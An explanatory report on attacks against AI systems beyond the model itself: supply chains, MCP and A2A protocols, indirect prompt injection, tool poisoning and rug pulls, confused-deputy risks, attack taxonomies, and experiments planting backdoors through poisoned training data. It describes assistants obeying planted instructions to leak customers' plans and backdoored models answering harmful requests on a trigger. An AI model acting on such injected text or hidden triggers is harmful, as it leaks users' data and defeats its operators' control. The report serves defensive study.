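# Security threats to AI systems beyond the model: training data, tools and agent protocols

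## What surrounds the model in an AI system

An AI system includes a model, the data the model learned from, the software that runs it, the tools it can call and, increasingly, other AI systems to which it hands work. The model is a large file of numbers, learned from data, that turns one text, image or sound into another. Separate companies and individuals supply these parts, often without knowing of one another.

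Security researchers describe such a system by its attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can influence the system or take something from it. Many of those points lie on a trust boundary, where data or commands pass from an untrusted party to a trusted one. For example, a trust boundary separates a stranger's web page from the program that feeds the page to a model.

Attacks on AI systems differ from attacks carried out with AI. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, AI is the instrument, and the target may contain no AI. An attack on an AI system targets the model or one of the parts around it, and the attacker may need nothing more advanced than a text editor. Some attacks are both. For example, an outsider can exploit a weakness in a company's AI system to take control of its AI assistant, then use the assistant against the company.

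### From collected data to a working assistant

A travel agency that wants an AI assistant to answer customers' emails, look up bookings and plan trips will build very little of the software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides the software behind such a system into data acquisition, training, inference (running the finished model) and a shared infrastructure layer.

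Training data comes from web crawls, purchased feeds and companies' internal records. Anyone who writes a public web page may therefore supply data, usually without knowing it, and the model's developer trusts that person with a small share of what the model learns. Sources also change without notice. If a crawling service changes how it removes duplicates, the dataset changes even though nobody touched the training code. Human annotators supply labels and rankings, which teach the model what counts as a good answer. Training data often includes logs from running systems too, so the agency's own customers may supply some of it.

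In training, the developer runs software such as PyTorch on this data to produce a checkpoint, the file that holds the model's learned numbers. A second company may then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of travel questions. Both companies can shape the model's behaviour without the agency being able to tell from the file. A person can inspect a script, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, but inspecting a checkpoint does not reveal how the model will behave. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show that the checkpoint has not changed since it was published, but not which data or procedure produced it.

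The file then goes to a registry, a public catalogue from which people find or install software, models or tools by name. Hugging Face is the main one for models that anyone may download. The agency trusts the registry, and whoever controls the entry, to supply what the name describes. It has to keep trusting them, because an entry can undergo a silent change, in which its content or what it points to changes while its name stays the same. An agency that rents a model over the internet doesn't use the registry but depends on its provider in much the same way, since the provider can replace the model without changing its address.

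Serving software, such as Ollama, vLLM or llama.cpp, loads the checkpoint, accepts requests and returns answers. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing the AI Agent* that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run such programs directly exposed to untrusted networks. The serving program handles every customer email that reaches the model, and it controls expensive computing hardware. The agency therefore trusts the developers of the program, and of each software package inside it, with both the emails and the hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects and found that it declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which drew in a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A small agency may run far less code, but it is unlikely to have read any of it.

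So far the agency has a model that can write about bookings but cannot look one up. Once other software connects the model to the booking system, it becomes an agent, an AI system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of such a system as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agency using the agent sets its goals and permissions. Tool suppliers receive whatever the agent sends them and often hold a key to one of the agency's accounts.

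Memory consists of notes from earlier work that the agent later feeds back to the model, so a false note can affect answers days later. The agent may also search a store of documents while it answers a question, and anyone who can edit those documents can change what the model reads without retraining it. Agent skills are downloadable packages of instructions, often with code, that teach an agent a task. A skill's author may therefore be able to instruct the model and run a program on the agency's machine. Other companies' agents may also take on part of a job and return the result.

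### How a model reaches a tool

Connecting M models to N data sources one pair at a time takes up to M × N pieces of custom code. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this the integration problem in *Systematization of Knowledge*. For example, ten applications and fifty tools would need up to 500 connectors, but only 60 if they all used one protocol. The most widely used protocol for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

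The Model Context Protocol specification's *Architecture* page (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application the user sees. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data and may run on the user's machine or on the internet. The host creates a separate component for each server, called a client, which communicates only with that server. The host keeps the full conversation, and by design no server should be able to read all of it or see into another server.

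Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant whether to pack an umbrella for New York. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The application connects to a weather server. Older accounts of MCP, that of Gaire and colleagues among them, describe an opening handshake and a lasting session at this point. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed both in the version of 28 July 2026, and each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities.
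2. The client asks which tools the server offers. The server replies with a list that gives, for each tool, a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects.
3. The host places these descriptions in the model's context, the body of text the model works from when it produces its next output.
4. The model picks the weather tool and fills in "New York" as the location.
5. The client sends the call to the server, and the server runs the tool.
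6. The result comes back, usually as text, though a server can also return images, sound or links to files. The host adds it to the context, and the model either answers the customer or picks another tool.

Outside text enters the model's context twice in this exchange, in the description at step 3 and in the result at step 6. The server's owner wrote the description, but the model treats it as trusted context, according to Yang and colleagues.

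The protocol's safeguards are uneven. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations, which are optional notes on how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person who can refuse each call always be present. Servers must check inputs, control access and clean outputs. These requirements do little to protect against a server whose owner is hostile, though they help when the owner is honest but careless. Servers also have ordinary software bugs, which researchers have since counted on public MCP servers.

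A server can also change its list of tools at any time. It should notify clients that have asked for such notices, but the notice goes to the application and does not ask the user for approval. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued two months before the July version, warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or reach new data without fresh approval. Names also offer little protection, because two servers may both offer a tool called "search" and the protocol does not guarantee that server names are unique.

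### How agents pass work to one another

MCP connects an application to tools and data, whereas the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects independent agents (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). Google published A2A in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since August 2026.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the current version from a developer's side. Suppose the travel assistant needs a car to take its customer to the airport, and a transfer company runs an agent that arranges cars. The company publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed address on its website that lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. The assistant fetches the card, chooses a connection method that both sides support and sends its request.

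The company's agent may reply directly to a simple question. For anything longer, it opens a task with its own identifier, and the assistant follows the task through states such as submitted, working and completed. A task can also pause while the company's agent waits for more information or proof of identity. The task's final output, here perhaps a booking confirmation, is called an artifact.

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the assistant cannot see its model, tools, memory or plans. Other agents use the list of skills on its card to decide where to send work, but the company behind the agent writes that list itself, and Ghumare likens the examples in it to product copy. Proof of identity can establish which company an agent belongs to, but not that its answer is correct or free of hidden instructions. Accepting another agent's output as valid without checking it is a form of implicit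 trust, which the NSA also counts among the risks of MCP systems.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model cannot dependably tell whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. The agency's instructions, the customer's question, the tool descriptions and the text of a web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the problem to the same ability that makes these models useful, which is following instructions written in ordinary language. A model may follow such instructions wherever they occur in the sequence.

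Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, but developers can only make prompt injection less likely to succeed. They can mark which text comes from outside and tell the model to ignore instructions in it, but the same model then has to apply that rule to unfamiliar wording.

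Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and gets a model to produce something its maker forbade. In a prompt injection, the user may well be the victim.

### The confused deputy

The other weakness is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. It also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

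The compiler used its own right to access the billing file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. Hardy attributes this to the program having authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using for each request. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer required to supply such a token could not do so for the billing file, because he never had one.

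A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The travel assistant could easily become one because it holds the agency's key to the booking system and works for customers who have no such key. If a customer emails a request to change a stranger's reservation and the assistant passes it on, the booking system accepts the change because the key is valid. The records show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes of a similar case.

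Agents make Hardy's problem worse in one respect, because a misleading request can reach them through any text they read. His compiler took the request through a single field, the name of an output file.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. Suppose a customer has asked the travel assistant to arrange a surprise anniversary trip, and the plan is in the booking system. While comparing hotels, the assistant opens a web page where somebody has added a sentence asking AI assistants to send their customer's itinerary to an outside address. If the model treats that sentence as part of its task, it looks up the plan and sends it. The attack uses only abilities the agency wanted the assistant to have: looking up bookings, reading hotel pages and sending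 messages.

Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the leak. An assistant that cannot see bookings has nothing to leak, and one that reads only pages the agency wrote never sees the stranger's sentence. An assistant that cannot send anything may still misbehave after reading that sentence, but it cannot send the plan to anyone.

Blocking every route by which data can leave is hard because, according to Willison, even loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click can send data out. An ordinary email account supplies all three abilities. MCP makes the problem harder by encouraging people to combine tools from different makers. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, but the dangerous combination exists only on the user's machine, where no single supplier is responsible for it. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination altogether. That advice addresses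 data theft, but an assistant that cannot send anything out might still cancel a user's trip if a web page contained an instruction to do so.

### What the attacks are called

Five terms cover most of the ways in which outsiders exploit these parts.

- *Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples in the data from which a model learns. The attacker needs no access to the model, only to something its developer will collect, such as a web page or a shared dataset.
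- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary testing can easily miss it.
- *Indirect prompt injection* uses instructions hidden in content an AI system reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them. The attacker never has to communicate with the system, because an email, document or web page carries the text in.
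- *Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions to the model in the description of a tool. Since the description enters the model's context along with all the others, it can influence the model even if the model never calls that tool.
- A *supply-chain attack* harms users by tampering with software, data or files they obtain from others. The victims typically install the altered part themselves, from a source they already trust.

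These terms overlap, and the formal classifications make finer distinctions. Data poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, and uploading a model with a backdoor to a registry for others to download is a supply-chain attack. An attack in which a tool's author rewrites its description after users have approved the tool is both tool poisoning and a supply-chain attack.

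## How the research developed and how attacks are classified

Research on these attacks is older than most of the products they now affect. Data poisoning came out of work on spam filters in the 2000s, and backdoors out of work on image recognition in the 2010s. Prompt injection and tool poisoning are newer because both require a model that follows written instructions. Tool poisoning also requires a model that can call tools.

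### Attacks on training

In 2006 Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. Spam filters and intrusion detectors had begun to learn from the traffic they handled, and some of that traffic came from the people they were meant to stop. The paper separated causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and look for mistakes in the trained model. It also separated attacks on one input from indiscriminate ones, and attacks on integrity, which get something harmful accepted as harmless, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. These distinctions let researchers compare attacks on very different systems, and later classifications still use versions of them.

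In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated a causative attack on SpamBayes, a free filter that learned how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sent spam containing many ordinary words, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, even in legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter useless, and a narrower version of the attack blocked a single message the victim was expecting. The poisoned messages were correctly labelled as spam, so checking the labels would not have exposed them.

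Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) treated the choice of a poisoned example as an optimisation problem. A support vector machine separates two classes by placing a boundary between them with as wide a margin as it can. The attacker adds one example, x, to the training data and wants the resulting classifier, f, to do badly on a separate set of examples. The quantity to maximise is

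L(x) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

where yₖ is the correct label of example k, either +1 or −1, and f(xₖ) is the classifier's score for it. Each term is zero when the classifier is right by a comfortable margin, and it grows as the score moves towards the wrong side. The difficulty is that f depends on x, since the classifier learns from the added example. The paper worked out how f shifts as x changes, which made it possible to improve x gradually. On images of handwritten digits, a single added example raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent. The training sets held only about 100 images, so one example was already about 1 per cent of the data.

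In late 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that image changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake one object for another. Most attention then shifted to altered inputs of this kind for much of the next decade. These experiments suited academic work because anyone with a public model and public images could repeat them and compare results. The attacker usually controlled one input and had no influence over the data, files or software around the model. Practitioners later criticised this emphasis as remote from the attacks they faced.

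Training a large network was expensive, so many companies paid a cloud service to do it or started from a model that someone else had trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017) showed that a hostile supplier could return a network that passed the customer's tests and misbehaved only when a trigger was present. One such network recognised American road signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the network for another task, and the trigger still cut accuracy by an average of 25 per cent.

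It was still unclear whether an outsider could tamper with the enormous datasets used to train newer models. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that this was possible in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so the owner of an address can change a picture after the curators have checked it. Some of the addresses belonged to expired domains that were for sale. The paper estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Datasets copied from Wikipedia were also vulnerable, because a harmful edit could enter the copy before an editor removed it. The researchers told the datasets' maintainers and proposed defences. Their result concerned access to the data, and later experiments have tested how little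 poisoned text is enough to change a language model.

### Attacks on what a running model reads

Applications built on language models gave outsiders a way to attack that did not involve training. In February 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, hostile text is planted in material the application reads, whereas in most earlier demonstrations of prompt injection a user typed it in. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built around GPT-4. The planted text could make an assistant mislead its user or give away data, and in one test application it spread from one assistant to another by email. A hostile web page could redirect whatever the assistant was doing, a broader effect than that of an altered image, which makes a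 classifier wrong only about that image.

A month later OpenAI introduced plugins, services from other companies that ChatGPT could call. Each plugin came with a description that the model used to decide when to call it. By May the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that text on a web page, fetched through one plugin, could make ChatGPT call another. Attacks could now cause harm through a chatbot's actions in the user's other accounts, as well as through what it wrote.

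OpenAI ended plugins in 2024, but MCP still gives the model the supplier's own description of a tool. OpenAI had reviewed plugins before listing them, whereas from November 2024 anyone could publish an MCP server without central review, and any compatible application could connect to it.

In April 2025 the Swiss security company Invariant Labs published a notice that named tool poisoning, an attack that puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. The model receives the whole description, but the application may show the user only part of it, so the user can approve a tool without seeing those instructions. The notice also described shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. A poisoned description can reach the model as soon as someone connects the tool's server, whereas indirect prompt injection through a web page requires the assistant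 to open the page.

### How the classifications divide the field

The classification closest to the Berkeley scheme comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the stage at which they occur, by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker knows and can control. The goals are to make a system unusable, to corrupt its output, to extract private information and, for generative models, to bypass the limits on their use. An attacker may control the training data, the model itself, or outside material the system reads while running. NIST published this edition in March 2025, and it was still current in December 2026.

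ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate purpose. This suits security teams investigating a break-in, who often need to know what the intruder was trying to do at each point. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics in the July 2026 version, from reconnaissance and initial access through to data theft and damage. Fourteen of them have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so ATLAS presents an attack on an AI system as mostly a conventional intrusion. The two additional tactics are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by poisoning it.

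MITRE has quickly expanded ATLAS to cover agents. In 2025, the security company Zenity helped it add 14 techniques and subtechniques for agents, including tampering with an agent's memory. In October of that year, MITRE also added a tactic for moving from one system to another. It notes that agents are attractive targets for this tactic because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

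*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks first by the attacker's final aim. Its scheme has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. "Goal hijacking" is one objective, and direct prompt injection is one of four techniques for achieving it. The scheme also includes 25 categories of harmful content, which most security catalogues leave out, because an attacker may combine a prompt that gets past a content filter with data theft. Separate taxonomies cover MCP and the supply chain.

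The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists instead. OWASP (2025) issued a list for agents in December 2025, which covers the model as an actor with tools and memory. OWASP (2026) issued the current list for applications built on large language models in August 2026. That list covers the model as a component of an application, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security-testing company Invicti.

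| Place | Language-model applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
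| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means that a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Unbounded consumption includes requests that cost the attacker almost nothing but run up a large computing bill for the victim. OWASP's lists cover more than attacks, since several entries need no attacker. A model can produce misinformation by itself, and one agent's mistake can set off a cascade of failures. Another OWASP list, which covers only MCP, was still in beta in November 2026.

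The narrowest scheme covers only MCP. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined what an attacker could control, forge or exhaust in each part of the MCP specification. They identified 38 threats and sorted them into five categories by the kind of repair each needs. For example, hostile text in tool descriptions and misleading tool names are in the same category because both require the host to check what a server supplies before showing it to the model. Hostile text in fetched documents is in another category because the remedy is to keep outside content separate within the host.

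### One tampered description in each scheme

Suppose the travel agency has approved the weather server described earlier. The server's owner then adds an instruction to the tool's description that leads the model to hand over customers' travel plans. The tool's code and name stay the same.

| Scheme | Closest entry | Other entries that apply |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | Loss of privacy, as the attacker's goal |
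| ATLAS, MITRE | AI agent tool poisoning, in its form for definitions and instructions | Supply-chain compromise through an agent tool; harmful update after adoption; prompt injection |
| Language-model list, OWASP | None specific to tool descriptions | Prompt injection; supply chain; sensitive information disclosure |
| Agent list, OWASP | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse |
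| Beta list for MCP, OWASP | Tool poisoning | Prompt injection through context; supply-chain attacks |
| Cisco's framework, Chang and colleagues | Goal hijacking, as the attacker's objective | Threats in the separate MCP and supply-chain taxonomies |
| MCP-38, Shen and colleagues | Tool description poisoning | Change of behaviour after approval; theft of data |

The schemes broadly agree that the attack works by getting the model to follow an instruction in text from an outside party. They differ over whether to classify it by that mechanism or by how the text arrived. NIST's taxonomy, published a month before Invariant Labs' notice, has no separate class for tool descriptions, so the example is classified by mechanism. OWASP's agent list gives more weight to how the text arrived. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, defines the list's supply-chain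 entry to include poisoned tools and connections to MCP servers. Two organisations could therefore record the same incident differently in their statistics, one under prompt injection and the other under supply chain.

A few entries resemble the example but do not cover it. "Data and model poisoning", in OWASP's language-model list, concerns material that goes into a model or its search index, and the tampered description changes neither. "Hidden context exposure" mentions tool definitions, but as something an outsider might read. Cisco's "communication compromise" objective includes tampering with tool calls in transit between parts of a system, but in the example nobody intercepts the text, which the server's owner sends deliberately.

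Because the tool's description changed after the agency approved it, the attack also fits a separate ATLAS technique, in which an attacker publishes something legitimate, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a harmful version. MITRE calls this a "rug pull". Shen and colleagues also list it as a separate threat, in their category for identity and the supply chain, and complain that OWASP's agent list splits it across several entries. Their own scheme also needs two entries for the weather tool, because the two problems require different checks. A digital signature can reveal that a description has changed since the agency approved it, but someone has to examine the text to judge whether it is misleading.

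Sources differ even on what "tool poisoning" covers. Invariant Labs used the term for instructions in tool descriptions. MITRE also applies it to tools whose code secretly does something extra and to tools designed to return hostile text. If a legitimate tool fetches a web page where a third party has planted instructions, MITRE classifies that as indirect prompt injection. OWASP's beta entry includes compromised outputs but distinguishes these cases less clearly. Anyone comparing counts of "tool poisoning" has to check which cases each count includes.

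The example fits worst in ATT&CK, the catalogue for ordinary computer systems, where Shen and colleagues found only a general entry for supply-chain compromise. They conclude that existing frameworks do not adequately cover poisoned descriptions. However, they tested that claim against ATT&CK and did not review ATLAS. MITRE largely closed the gap within four months by adding tool poisoning to ATLAS on 30 March 2026, the month *MCP-38* appeared, and giving descriptions their own subtechnique in July.

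### Where the entries and ranks come from

None of these schemes measures how often attacks occur. NIST's taxonomy is based on a survey of published research, so it gives more detail on the attacks researchers have studied most, such as altered inputs. A widely studied attack can still have few victims. As Chang and colleagues point out, the taxonomy is explicitly not meant to be exhaustive, so an attack missing from it is not necessarily rare.

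ATLAS comes closer to recording what has happened. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of evidence for ATLAS techniques. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Buying a lapsed domain to alter a dataset, the route that Carlini and colleagues described, is classified as "Demonstrated".

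One incident is enough for the top level, "Realized", so a technique that attackers have used once gets the same rating as one they use every day. The level of a general entry also may not apply to every form of the attack. Tool poisoning as a whole is "Realized", but that rating is based on tools with harmful code, such as a published MCP server that stole users' emails. MITRE rates poisoned descriptions "Demonstrated" and poisoned replies only "Feasible". According to its July 2026 assessment, the attack in the weather example had worked in demonstrations but had no confirmed use in a real incident.

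*MCP-38* has a looser standard. Shen and colleagues included a threat only if they found documented evidence that it had succeeded, but they counted success in a laboratory as much as success against a real victim. Their sources were a public vulnerability database, security advisories, researchers' demonstrations and observations of MCP registries. For poisoned descriptions, they cite reports from users of two registries, Smithery and Glama. Such reports are evidence that somebody wrote a hostile description, but not that it harmed anyone, which may be why MITRE's rating is lower.

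OWASP's agent list came from more than a year of work by over 100 contributors, with a review board of outside experts. Its order reflects their judgement of what matters most, which rightly takes into account both how severe an attack would be and how often it happens. The language-model list used to rely on judgement in the same way, but for the 2026 edition OWASP (2026) tested the experts' ranking against incident records for the first time.

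According to Invicti, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote still carried three-quarters of the weight in the ranking, and the records one-quarter. Excessive agency ranked similarly in both and rose from sixth place to third. The experts put prompt injection first, where it stayed, but on the records alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the records, and it finished seventh.

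OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to defence, arguing in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the records cannot confirm it because they do not show how many attacks were blocked. The argument is also convenient, since a high count would equally have supported ranking prompt injection first. The choice of source may also explain the low count. Vulnerability databases mainly hold reported flaws in named products. A company whose assistant obeyed a hidden instruction in an email may have no such flaw to report, and may prefer not to publicise the incident. The databases also include flaws that nobody ever exploited, so even the incident part of the ranking does not count attacks.

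Agreement between the schemes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco both helped write the NIST taxonomy, and Sotiropoulos lists both on the review board for OWASP's agent list. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, sits on the same board, and his company supplied agent techniques to ATLAS. The overlap helps keep the vocabulary consistent, but it also means that an entry on three lists may reflect one group's judgement.

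Comparisons made by a scheme's own creators need similar care. Chang and colleagues grade five frameworks or groups of frameworks on seven points, and only their own, Cisco's, is rated as covering all seven. They mark ATLAS as not covering tools and multi-agent systems, although MITRE had added techniques for agents two months earlier.

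## Experiments on poisoned training data

Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter web-scale datasets, but they did not show how much of a dataset an attacker would have to change to affect a language model trained on it. Researchers usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text.

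If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, or learned number. By that rule, a 600-million-parameter model trains on 12 billion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data would need to plant 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger.

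### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on the usual amount of text for that size, and also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

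The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is low for text that a language model predicts well and very high for random tokens. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

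With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in total. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's usual training data, but only 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the largest model's training data, the older figure, would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

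Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and the charts it published fit this explanation. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250.

The result also held in a second set of experiments that did not involve gibberish. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Even with very different shares, the attack was similarly successful once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made them somewhat less effective,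 perhaps because a model needs several separate updates to learn the association.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones.

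### Training after the poison

The team took all of these measurements during or just after the poisoned stage of training. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, so the team also trained some of the German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The team had only three such comparisons and did not draw a general rule from them.

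Clean training may also help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice, even as it weakens it. Just after poisoning, a model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. In one run, these mistaken switches soon disappeared during clean training, while the response to the real trigger weakened much more slowly.

Post-training is a harder test of whether a backdoor persists than further training on clean text. It turns a pretrained model into an assistant using example conversations, ratings of answers and rewards for completed tasks. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive it, but they used small models and only the example-conversation stage, and they say they have not assessed realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors that trigger gibberish survived post-training,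 while those that trigger harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they had inserted them by fine-tuning after pretraining.

The 250-document result therefore concerns how few poisoned documents a model needs to learn a simple behaviour. It does not establish that the behaviour reaches a finished product. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen text into a training set at all, rather than the number of documents needed.

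### Whether planted text reaches the training set

Before training a model on web data, developers use software to collect pages, extract the text and discard most of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text would survive this process. The attacker it models posts messages in bulk, as propaganda campaigns do, but targets web crawlers instead of human readers. This attacker owns none of the websites and can only leave public comments.

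Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the step before.

1. The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which many training datasets are based. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of them.
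2. They replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own short questions and answers, then ran software that extracts the text. The planted comments survived in 71.9 per cent of cases.
3. They put the extracted text through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. General rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8 per cent of the pages. A filter for English then passed 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and a quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together these come to about 5.5 per cent.

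The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. The filters screen whole pages for poor text, not for attacks. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2 per cent, and the team did not consider the difference significant. Most of the planted comments lost at this stage were therefore on pages that the filters would have rejected anyway.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent of documents. The comparison shows how much of the data attackers could potentially poison, but no attacker would reach all of it, since the 0.13 per cent figure assumes a planted comment on every page that has comments. The denominators also differ, because the first figure is a percentage of pages crawled and the second is a percentage of documents kept.

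The first factor is probably too high as well. A page with comments may require an account, hold comments for review or block automated posting. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23 per cent, let people post without an account. If the attacker could not post on the other pages and the later steps worked equally well, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 per cent. The team did not test this on live websites, where the experiment could have harmed people.

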